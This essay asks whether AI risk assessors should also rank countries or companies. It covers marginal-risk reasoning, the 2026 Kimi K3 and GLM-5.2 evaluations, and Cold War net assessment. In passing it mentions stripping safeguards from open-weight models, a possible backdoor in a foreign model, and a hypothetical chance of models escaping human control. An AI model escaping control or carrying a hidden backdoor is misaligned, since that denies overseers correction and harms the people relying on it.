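# Should bodies that assess AI risk also judge how their own country or company compares with rivals?

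## What exactly would be kept apart?

Governments and companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence also employ people to estimate how dangerous it is. Some of these people also estimate how far their own country or company is ahead of its rivals or behind them. Both estimates draw on much the same tests, so the same staff often produce them and publish them in the same document. One worry is that an assessor who reports on its own side's position may end up arguing for that side. The opposite worry is that an assessor barred from making comparisons will misjudge the danger because it doesn't know what other systems can already do.

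Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (programming the part of a website that visitors see), and it took first place on a public ranking, the Frontend Code Arena. The next day David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, warned that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race to China. He blamed American policy, including a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Within about a day, a coding score had become a ranking of countries and then an argument against a safety rule, but nobody involved had estimated the danger that such a rule is meant to catch.

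### From a score to a policy

Arguments like this one conflate four activities: measuring a capability, assessing a risk, estimating comparative standing and advocating a policy. Kimi K3 is a useful example for distinguishing them because two government bodies tested it within a week. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

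A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. In one, the two institutes had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once.

A risk assessment estimates how likely a system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be, given its capabilities and safeguards. The institutes did part of this. They judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone had given it a way in, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. They added that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They did not estimate how many attackers would use the model or how much damage would follow.

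Such an estimate can concern absolute risk, which is the risk a system poses whatever other systems exist, or marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what other available systems already pose. Marginal risk depends on which systems are in the baseline. The previous strongest open-weight model for hacking (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It reached step 11 on average, so Kimi K3 adds some risk relative to it. But four publicly released closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters to themselves, had already completed the same network, and an assessor who counts those will find a smaller addition. Whether to count them is debatable, because users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of doing so for a newer Z.ai model at a few thousand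 dollars of computing.

Comparative standing is how far one country or company is ahead of or behind its rivals. The strongest American models averaged step 28.5 on the simulated network. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the engine that runs scripts in Chrome, they ran code of their own choosing 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests to measure the most the models could do, but the public versions keep them on. A model can therefore be well behind its rivals and still pose more risk in the hands of the public. The institutes do not draw that conclusion, but it is consistent with their findings, and it is a good reason not to use one number for both risk and standing.

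Standing is often expressed as a capability lag, measured in months. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from another Chinese company, 800 points on a scale that combines several tests, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times DeepSeek's. The American model that performed most like DeepSeek's was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old, so CAISI put DeepSeek about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

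Advocacy begins when someone says what should be done. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire treated other estimates, which put the American lead at seven months, as a sign that chip export controls were working, then called for tighter ones.

### Who does the work

AI companies test their own models and sometimes compare themselves with rivals, as DeepSeek did when it estimated that it was three to six months behind. Government institutes test models from many companies. One of these institutes, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it in June 2025, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's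 AI Action Plan* (2026). IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reports that President Trump later announced he would officially rename artificial intelligence. NIST's site now has a page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose duties include both testing for national-security risks and assessing "the state of international SI competition".

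Independent testers include Arena, which runs the ranking that Sacks cited, and Carnegie Mellon University, which built the browser test. Intelligence agencies routinely compare countries. They also have an older practice called net assessment, which studies one's own side together with an opponent to inform strategy. The US intelligence community's March 2026 threat assessment called China "the most capable competitor in this field", as The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* reported. A House bill, the *China AI Threat Assessment Act of 2025*, would have the Director of National Intelligence produce a formal estimate on Chinese AI systems.

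### What "apart" could mean

The strongest separation gives the jobs to different organisations. House appropriators drafted a bill in April 2026 that would have the State Department compare Chinese AI with American systems. The department would rely on "independent, publicly available benchmarks", according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026), so it would not need to run its own tests. This could make the comparison less accurate. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI put the gap at eight months, using a suite that included held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public, so models are unlikely to have trained on them. An organisation without access to such tests may misjudge the gap even if it acts in good faith.

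The *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Husted and Warner, instead combines the two tasks. A single subparagraph calls for both an evaluation of Chinese models' skill at cyber attack, biology and automating AI research, and a comparison of those models with the best American ones.

Without splitting into two organisations, a body can give the jobs to different teams that share test results but have different managers. This protects the risk team only as far as the head of both teams allows. A body can also keep one team and publish separate documents. CAISI has tended to put everything in one document. Its first DeepSeek evaluation, published in 2025, covered performance, cost, security, censorship and worldwide adoption. In its study of GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) gave the model's rank among open-weight models and its lag behind the American frontier in the same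 sentence, and also described Z.ai's market value and revenue.

The mildest form of separation would limit what assessors can claim. The same people would do all the work, but they could say only that one model scored higher than another on a named test, not that a country leads in AI. A looser rule would allow comparisons only where they are needed to assess marginal risk.

The separation could also be made at different points. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, combines comparison with policy but does not test models. The framework in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* starts with the choice of which outcomes of competitiveness to measure and ends with policy options. People who fear advocacy more than comparison would separate those options from the earlier steps, while people who think comparison already invites advocacy would separate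 comparison from risk assessment.

### How an assessor becomes an advocate

Advocacy capture occurs when an assessor's questions, methods, wording or publication are slanted towards the case its sponsor wants to make. This can happen without any false statement.

The choice of which questions to ask about which models can skew a comparison. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to examine Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quoted the passage in a letter to Lutnick. An assessor who checks only foreign models for a fault will find it only in foreign models, however careful the work. The skew can also disadvantage the home side. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler, who formerly led AI diplomacy at the State Department, complained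 that until 2026 UK AISI had published evaluations only of American systems.

Smaller choices of method can also tilt a comparison. To compare costs, CAISI filtered out American models that performed much worse than DeepSeek V4 on public benchmarks or cost much more per token (the unit of text by which developers bill). That left only GPT-5.4 mini, and DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than it on five of seven benchmarks. Those criteria are reasonable, but other reasonable criteria might have given a different answer. CAISI did commit to its overall set of benchmarks before it saw the results, which guards against the crudest abuse.

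Wording can slant an accurate result. CAISI headed its first DeepSeek evaluation with the phrase "Finds Shortcomings and Risks". In the Kimi K3 assessment, the two institutes opened their summary with the gap between the model and the leading ones, and mentioned the completed attack on the simulated network only near the end. Lutnick then said, in a post quoted by Damus (2026), that the United States "continues to lead in frontier AI". His claim was about frontier AI in general, but the institutes had tested hacking and had called their results preliminary.

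Control over publication is the hardest route to detect from outside, because a withheld report cannot be criticised. Remler recalled that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, and that the results sat inside the Commerce Department for months. He put the delay down to indecision, and delay alone does not prove capture. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out an executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

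### A stake can push either way

Capture is harder to correct for because sponsors do not always want the same answer. Sacks used "we are falling behind" to argue for relief from rules, while the House Homeland Security Committee used a similar premise to argue for building more. The committee held that Chinese models no longer trail by a safe six months in critical areas such as cybersecurity, and it put "Build the American Alternative" first among its recommendations.

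The claim "we are ahead" tends to support existing policy. When CAISI found in 2025 that American models beat DeepSeek's, Lutnick thanked Trump for the AI Action Plan (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*). Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that China's chips were falling further behind, in significant part because of export controls. But a lead that looks fragile can also support new requests. In April 2026, Mahmood told the House select committee that China was about seven months behind and asked for well-resourced government offices devoted to AI.

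Published estimates of the gap vary enough to give an assessor plenty of choice. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote, after Kimi K3 appeared, that the gap with the US had shrunk to "a matter of weeks". Four months later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote of a lag of up to nine months. Both may be defensible, as the dates and the measures differ. A reader who suspects an assessor of bias still needs to know what the sponsor wants before guessing whether the estimate is too high or too low.

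### The two positions

Few proposals explicitly call for separating risk assessment from judgments of how a country or company compares with rivals, and the closest arguments address related questions. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity* (McBride, 2024) argues that NIST should stick to measurement science, because interested parties would try to influence any verdict on a specific AI system. Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose mission of economic growth could conflict with safety, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Neither argument mentions ranking countries, and McBride's would also count against much risk evaluation, but both extend naturally to such rankings. If a verdict on one product attracts pressure, a verdict on the nation's position should attract more, because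 ministers can claim credit for it or use it to ask for money. They have less reason to interfere with an assessor that never judges the country's standing, and foreign governments may find its warnings easier to believe.

People who want to combine the jobs start from what policymakers need. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one laboratory to evaluate models, identify security risks and give technical support to both export promotion and export controls. Remler wants published tests to supply the evidence for restricting Chinese models, since a ban without evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. Combining the jobs also saves scarce expertise, and assessing marginal risk requires some comparison anyway. Other people can still make comparisons when an assessor stays silent. One day after Kimi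 K3's release, a headline read *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published figures that showed a wide gap in hacking. If the two institutes had kept their comparison private, the public would have had little to go on besides the coding ranking.

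## Why might a risk assessor need to compare rivals?

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model that could help someone break into a hospital's computers. Holding the model back will prevent little harm if the attacker can download another that is just as good. The most direct reason for letting risk assessors make comparisons is that nobody can tell whether such an alternative exists without looking at other developers' models. Supporters add that defenders can learn from comparisons how long they have to prepare, that one team can test every model in the same way, and that politicians will compare countries and companies whatever the assessors do.

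### When a similar model is already available

OpenAI faced this kind of decision in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how staff trained versions of the model for misuse, as a malicious user might. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even these versions did not reach the level of biological or hacking ability that the company classes as High. Staff also ran their biology tests on other open-weight models, and on most tests at least one of these matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI therefore thought the release was unlikely to significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Because this comparison only supported a separate finding about the model itself, a mistake about the rivals would have mattered less.

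*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would give comparison a larger role. It recommends the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and less demanding measures for models well below them. This rule could miss a model like GLM-5.2, which CAISI placed well behind the best closed models at hacking but probably ahead of every other open-weight one. Such a model gives attackers who can't access the closed models more capability than they had before. Comparing a model with other open-weight models, as OpenAI did, is a better way to identify that risk.

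Safeguards matter as much as ability in these comparisons. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology, but GLM-5.2 refused none of the harmful tasks in the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, the yearly chance of a serious attack is 2.0% if a company releases its model, and 1.5% if it does not but a rival's model is available. The marginal risk of the release is therefore 0.5 percentage points.

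Now suppose the company overrated the rival's model, and the chance without the release is really 0.5%. The marginal risk is then 1.5 points, three times as high, while the absolute risk with the model released is still 2.0%. A company that allowed itself to add up to one point would release the model on the first estimate and hold it back on the second, even though only its assessment of the rival's model had changed.

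*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating such increases in percentage points rather than as proportions, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Proportions would also make the company's error look ninefold instead of threefold, since the release raises the risk by about 33% on the first estimate and by 300% on the second.

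A company that wants to release its model gains by overrating its rivals in this comparison, even though its marketing would benefit from describing them as far behind. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, give several reasons to expect honest mistakes too. Rivals' published scores may be incomplete or exaggerated, and outsiders cannot see some safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether its own model had definitely passed the threshold for stricter protections, and it is unlikely to have been surer about a competitor's model.

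Releasing a model may add risk even if an equivalent already exists. Williams and colleagues point out that a release gives no extra help to attackers only if the attackers know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. The researchers consider that last condition unlikely to hold. For accidents, such as bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of users, so a second error-prone model adds to it even if it is identical to the first. And if each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, having both roughly doubles the chance that at least one will.

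### What to compare with

An assessor can avoid most of these difficulties by using a baseline that contains no rivals. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends asking whether AI models add to the risks that society already accepts from older technologies, such as search engines. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how to do this. The assessor breaks an attack into steps and uses historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review to estimate how each would go without language models. The assessor then estimates the same steps with language models and takes the difference.

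In the invented example, suppose the yearly chance of an attack would be 0.2% without any AI models. AI as a whole, including the rival's model, then adds 1.8 percentage points, whether or not the company overrated its rival. But if the rival's model will stay on the market regardless, the company needs to know what its own decision would change, and this figure doesn't measure that. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar point about commercial competition, saying that a fixed historical standard could handicap a developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

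Comparison with current models has the opposite fault. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model can look only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If five companies each added 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, it would rise by 2.5 points, yet no single release would look worse than the others. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds some value in comparing a new model with its competitors instead of with the web, but says that doing so routinely could let the overall risk grow exponentially. The safest course is to report both figures, because one measures the total risk AI has added and the other measures how much of it comes from the new model.

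### Everyone can cite everyone else

Some critics reject marginal risk as an excuse. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance every month of causing a pandemic. The post argues that this would not become acceptable just because another laboratory was equally careless. Williams and colleagues reply in part that biosecurity specialists do sometimes reason this way, since one more laboratory may add relatively little risk if several already work with a virus. But AI companies are not regulated as strictly as those laboratories.

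A commenter under the LessWrong post tried to show how little one developer can add to the total risk. In the commenter's example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed decides the outcome, and its system has only a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of catastrophe is about 89% with three developers and about 86% with two, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The post's author accepted that the original arithmetic, which had divided the risk roughly equally among developers, was too simple.

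But the example strengthens the objection. Each of the three developers could truthfully say that it adds less than three points, so a regulator that considered only marginal risk might approve all of them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also warns that if companies count the systems they expect competitors to build, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. But Williams and colleagues argue that in AI, comparison with competitors lets the least responsible company set the standard. By October 2025, at least six developers had safety policies that allowed for such comparisons, including Anthropic, whose policy let it lower its safeguards in some cases.

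Governments can make the same excuse about other countries. But the objection also supports having someone examine every developer. Williams and colleagues think a gradual build-up of risk is especially plausible if no regulator or other body monitors the total. A body that examined only its own country's models could not monitor that total.

### How long defenders have

Comparing rivals can also help an assessor estimate how long defenders have to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. They soon found more than 10,000 serious ones. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations. It acted quickly because it expected many other companies to have models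 of the same class within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. By June the slow part of the work was checking, disclosing and patching the flaws, so the forecast gave defenders an idea of how much they could finish before those models arrived.

Anthropic also sells a product that scans software for flaws and suggests patches, so it stands to gain somewhat from a sense of urgency. Still, the forecast has partly held up. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated network attacks. Six months after Anthropic's announcement, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten a much better defended network. This shows that one other company had reached this level, not the "many" in the forecast. The institute also turned off the models' safeguards for the test.

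Defenders most need to know when such abilities will be free to download. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A hospital that heard about Mythos Preview in April and planned on the older gap would have expected a downloadable equivalent between October and the following February. The newer gap would put the release between August and November. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the institute's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare.

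Past gaps are an uncertain guide to the next one. A company deciding on a release does harm if it overrates its rivals, while a hospital suffers if it underrates those rivals. When they are unsure, the company should therefore lean towards a lower estimate of the rivals and the hospital towards a higher one. An assessor who gives a range for who is ahead and by how much is more useful to both than one who gives a single best guess.

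### One team and one set of tests

Developers choose their own tests and settings, so their published scores are hard to compare. Running the same tests on every model removes much of this difficulty. CAISI, for example, found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but that its hacking ability was closer to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Separate announcements by the three companies would not have revealed this.

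Testing AI models takes skill. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, says a model's performance increasingly depends on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Testers have to try different set-ups to find the most a model can do. They then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. Few people can do this well, and governments struggle to hire them. The Federation of American Scientists notes that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times as much. A country that has trouble staffing one team to assess risk will find it even harder to staff a second to compare rivals.

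This is a good argument for sharing tests and testers, but a weaker one for having the same people write every conclusion. A single team can also leave gaps. UK AISI's December report covered only OpenAI's models, though the institute said it expected to test other companies' models later. A flaw in one team's method will also affect every model it tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, gives a separate estimate based on the group's own index. That estimate falls within or close to UK AISI's range, so having a second group do the measuring provides some reassurance that neither is badly wrong.

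### Comparisons that happen anyway

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. A week later, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it had "rocked the internet" by matching models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, the long tasks a model carries out by itself. The Trump administration was then debating how to release two new Anthropic models safely. CAISI did not finish its own assessment until 8 July. It found that at hacking, GLM-5.2 was weaker than Opus 4.8 and "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

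These findings are consistent, since a model can be good at office work or programming but less good at breaking into networks. But for about two weeks, anyone worried about hacking had only general enthusiasm to rely on. The delay matters more with open-weight models because, as Remler points out in Just Security, no ban can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Better evidence may not lead to better arguments, as Lutnick's sweeping claim after the Kimi K3 tests suggests. Remler would use test results to write standards for trustworthy models, and also wants the United States to "degrade China's AI developers". He expects that no current Chinese model would come close to passing these standards, though nobody has written them yet. He may be right, as CAISI has repeatedly found weak safeguards in Chinese models. But testers who know what result their readers expect are under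 pressure to find it, even if nobody orders them to. Because politicians will compare rivals anyway, testers have a reason to publish measurements quickly, but not necessarily to announce who is winning.

### Which comparisons does risk assessment need?

All the useful comparisons so far concern what is available, to whom and how soon. OpenAI wanted to know whether a similar model was already free to download, and Anthropic wanted to know when others would have one. Neither needed to say which country was ahead or whose policy had worked. One way to tell the two kinds of claim apart is to imagine the model came from a different country. If a company in California had released Kimi K3 with the same abilities, weak safeguards and downloadable weights, a hospital would face much the same danger from criminals who used it, but the national ranking would look quite different.

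A developer's nationality sometimes affects the risk. A government may have access to models that its companies keep from everyone else, and a foreign model might contain a backdoor, a hidden weakness that its maker could exploit. An assessor should report both, but as facts about who can use a model and what it contains.

The same number can support both kinds of claim. A hospital can use a gap of seven months to estimate how long it may have to patch its systems, and McGuire used a gap of that size to argue that export controls were working. Forbidding assessors to calculate gaps would therefore be pointless. A rule would have to cover what assessors say about the gaps, much as a 1983 US report on risk assessment separated estimating a danger from deciding what to do about it.

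If developers skip tests because they think a rival is about to overtake them, a close race is itself dangerous, and an assessor has a reason to study it. But the developers' behaviour depends on how close they believe the race is. An assessor can ask them about this belief, or track how long they spend on testing, without judging who is actually ahead.

### Proposals for a single hub

Two American think tanks want CAISI to become the government's centre for tracking AI around the world. IFP argues that the government was largely unprepared for the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5. Weeks after Mythos came out, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to it. IFP wants one expert team that can say when open-weight models become too dangerous in biology, how far American companies are ahead of Chinese ones, and what that means for export controls. The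 team would regularly test all models, open and closed, American and foreign.

IFP puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million a year and the cost of all its assigned tasks at $84 million. With $26 million, CAISI could run basic tests on new American and foreign models and do some research on international competition. IFP argues for a hub mostly on grounds of expertise and information, and the arguments about scarce testers and early warning support that case well. The question about export controls is broader, because the answer depends on the controls' cost and purpose as well as the size of the gap.

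Under the America First Policy Institute's plan, set out in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), CAISI would test models for chemical, biological and hacking risks and send senior national-security officials a quarterly report on international AI competition. It would also help American companies "win the AI race", act as their "front door" for requests such as deregulation, and use its measurements to oppose foreign rules like the EU's AI Act. Mahmood proposes $50–100 million a year for the centre, which has only 20 to 30 full-time staff.

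The need for early warning is a good reason for the quarterly report, at least if the report keeps to what rivals can do and when, but it doesn't justify making the same office responsible for the industry's success. A finding that an American model was too dangerous to release, or evidence that a foreign safety rule was working, would then count against one of the office's own goals. Mahmood recognises that others could capture the centre, and wants Congress to protect its mission by law. But the plan describes only the threat that a future administration might impose diversity programmes, and doesn't consider that a serving administration might want to hear that America is winning.

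## How have intelligence services compared their own side with an opponent?

American intelligence agencies have worked under a similar separation since the late 1940s. Their analysts estimate foreign countries' capabilities and intentions, and leave America's own forces and plans to the armed services and the White House. The agencies issue their joint judgments as National Intelligence Estimates. Ford (1993), in *Estimative Intelligence*, explains that an estimate pools every agency's evidence, sets out any dissenting views, and leaves a formal record so that later officers can judge how useful it was. The government has since declassified many Cold War estimates, and historians have checked them against what the Soviet Union turned out to have. AI assessment has no record that long, so the Cold War estimates are useful for examining whether assessors are more candid when they avoid comparison.

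### Why analysts looked only abroad

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates for more than fifteen years, gave the best-known reasons for keeping analysts at a distance from policy. Schmitt writes in *Truth to Power* that Kent treated intelligence work as a kind of social science in his 1949 book on strategic intelligence. He thought analysts would get nearer the truth through systematic research, as physicists do, and that people with a policy to defend would only get in the way. In a 1968 essay for CIA colleagues, Kent warned that some of the policymakers with the strongest views about what to do would fail a simple test on the facts.

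Kent's essay also gives a more modest reason, which is that many decisions depend on domestic matters, and officers who work "solely" on foreign intelligence know little about those. The same limit would apply to the American half of a military comparison, because an analyst who has never seen the war plans cannot say whether they would work. Kent did not want analysts to be isolated, though. His book said that being too far from policymakers was a greater danger than being too close, because analysts would then answer questions that nobody had asked.

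The military and the civilian intelligence agencies were also jealous of their roles and afraid of revealing anything that might help an opponent, according to *Net Assessment* (Bracken, 2006). In the 1950s this misled analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. The engines of the two main Soviet long-range bombers were so unreliable that few of the planes could have reached the United States, but only a handful of intelligence officers knew this, and they could not talk about it. RAND's studies therefore overrated the Soviet threat. This was more a failure to share secrets than a failure to compare, because the missing fact concerned the opponent. But Pentagon readers used the studies to judge how the two sides would act against each other, and they had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

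The separation also keeps the analysts who study the opponent from seeing what their own side is doing. Ford points out that American moves are part of the situation an estimator is trying to understand, and that the estimator often doesn't know about the most sensitive ones. An analyst who hasn't heard about an American exercise might mistake the Soviet alert it set off for preparation for an attack.

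### Attempts to join the two halves

Some questions require information about both sides. In the early 1950s the National Security Council, which advises the president, wanted to know how much damage the Soviet Union could do to the United States. The answer depended on Soviet bombers, which the CIA studied, and on American air defences, which were the responsibility of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. From 1952 to 1954 officials argued about who should combine the information on both, a dispute they called the "net estimates" problem.

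In June 1954 the council created a small committee for the purpose, and in February 1955 it set up a lasting version, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee. The military led it and the CIA's director was a member, so neither had to hand its secrets over entirely to the other. The subcommittee reported to the president on the likely course and results of a nuclear war between the two countries. Its surviving reports run from 1954 to 1963. By then Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had his own staff for such studies and saw little need for the subcommittee, and President Johnson closed it in 1965.

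The next attempt lasted much longer. Andrew Marshall, an economist who had spent more than twenty years at RAND, joined the National Security Council's staff in 1972 to work on net assessment. In 1973 he moved to the Pentagon as the first head of its Office of Net Assessment. Marshall had argued in 1966 that analysts can estimate a country's military power only relative to that of another country or alliance. If that is right, Kent's analysts could count Soviet tanks but could not say how strong the Soviet army was. The case for measuring marginal risk in AI rests on similar reasoning.

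### How a net assessment is made

An assessor begins by choosing which competition to study and how to measure it. During the Cold War, the office concentrated on the balance of long-range nuclear forces and the balance of conventional forces between NATO and the Soviet bloc in central Europe. *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010) describes four parts of the analysis and illustrates them with two imaginary neighbours, Green and Orange.

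The assessor first looks at trends over many years. Green buys modern combat aircraft for a decade but can't afford precision bombs for them, so it seems to pose little new danger. Then its economy grows and it buys the bombs, and Orange, which has nothing similar, is suddenly much more exposed. An analyst who compared only this year's forces with last year's would have had little warning. Bracken gives the real example of China, which had almost no missiles facing Taiwan in the mid-1980s and more than 800 twenty years later, although the change in any one year was small.

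The next factor is doctrine, meaning how each side plans to use its forces. In 1940 Germany defeated French and British forces mainly because it used its own in a new way. The French and British forces were larger overall, and a comparison based on tank numbers would have favored them.

The third part is to look for asymmetries, areas where one side is stronger or works differently. Green leads in the air, but Orange has the better army and navy, so each will prepare for a different war. Bracken compares this with the American car makers of the 1970s, who watched one another closely but overlooked Toyota and Nissan, whose factories ran on different principles.

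Finally, the assessor writes scenarios that reach twenty or twenty-five years ahead and tests them in war games. One team plays the opponent (Red), another plays the home side (Blue), and a third acts as referee. Playing Red makes people argue from the opponent's point of view, which guards against mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that an opponent thinks as we do.

A net assessment is a diagnosis of who is strong at what and where the balance is heading. Both Skypek and Bracken say that it stops there and leaves the choice of strategy to policymakers. In practice the separation seems to have been less strict. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) reported that Marshall's office also developed inventive ways of fighting adversaries, which is closer to choosing a strategy than to diagnosis. An office can also influence policy through its choice of subjects. Bracken credits net assessment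 with recognising Asia as an arena of competition in the 1980s, when few officials were worried about it. That may have been a good call, but it directed the Pentagon's attention, and a less scrupulous office could study only the places where its sponsor wanted to find a threat.

The office's accuracy is hard to judge because many of its papers are still secret and the people who describe its methods tend to admire them. Bracken, for example, worked with its practitioners for years, and Skypek thanks Marshall for discussing the article. The national estimates had faults, but they contained numbers that outsiders could check.

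### One main reader

Marshall's office made its judgements mostly in private, for very few readers. The Department of Defense's (2026) list of its past and present officials describes the director as principal adviser on net assessment to the defence secretary and deputy secretary. The director's job was to compare the standing, trends and prospects of American military power with those of other countries, to find threats and opportunities.

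A private assessment is less useful to a politician who wants to claim a victory or frighten Congress into spending. Outside critics also cannot examine it, and its influence depends heavily on one person's interest. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that the office's influence often rose and fell with the defence secretary's priorities and relationship with the director. Donald Rumsfeld read Marshall's work closely in the early 2000s, and Marshall remained director until January 2015, when he was in his nineties.

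On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed. Breaking Defense obtained the memo, which reassigned all the staff and cancelled the related contracts (*Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). A Pentagon spokesman suggested the office would return in another form, focused on the most pressing security challenges. According to The Independent, Senator Chuck Grassley, who had urged Hegseth to shut the office, called it wasteful and ineffective and said closing it would save more than $20 million a year. The following month the think tank CNAS (2025) published a defence of the office, arguing that its history warranted an urgent second look at the decision.

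Hegseth brought the office back in October 2025, with a smaller budget and a lower rank. The Department of Defense's August 2026 list still gives March 2025 as the end of the director's position, in a chapter that covers both abolished posts and posts that have lost rank. None of the public explanations was that the office had reached the wrong answer about China or Russia, so the episode isn't evidence that somebody punished it for a finding. It does show how exposed such a body is, because one official could close it by memo and decide seven months later how much of it to restore.

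Britain copied the idea and added a second job. In March 2021 the Ministry of Defence promised a new unit, the Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge, and set it up the following year. The office works for the defence secretary. It compares Britain and its allies with their opponents, and it also questions the ministry's own plans and assumptions. The questioning is meant to offset a weakness of such comparisons, which can easily end up flattering the side that makes them. The office is too new for anyone to check its forecasts against events.

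### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* checks dozens of the estimates that followed Kent's rule against later counts. Garthoff worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA in the late 1950s, and the CIA published the history, so its praise for the agency calls for some caution. The numbers are easier to trust because many of them are embarrassing for the agency.

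From 1955 to 1957, US national intelligence estimates projected that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers. It never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 that it used as refuelling tankers. The projections came from Air Force intelligence, and the CIA and the other agencies accepted them at first. The projections caused a public outcry over a "bomber gap".

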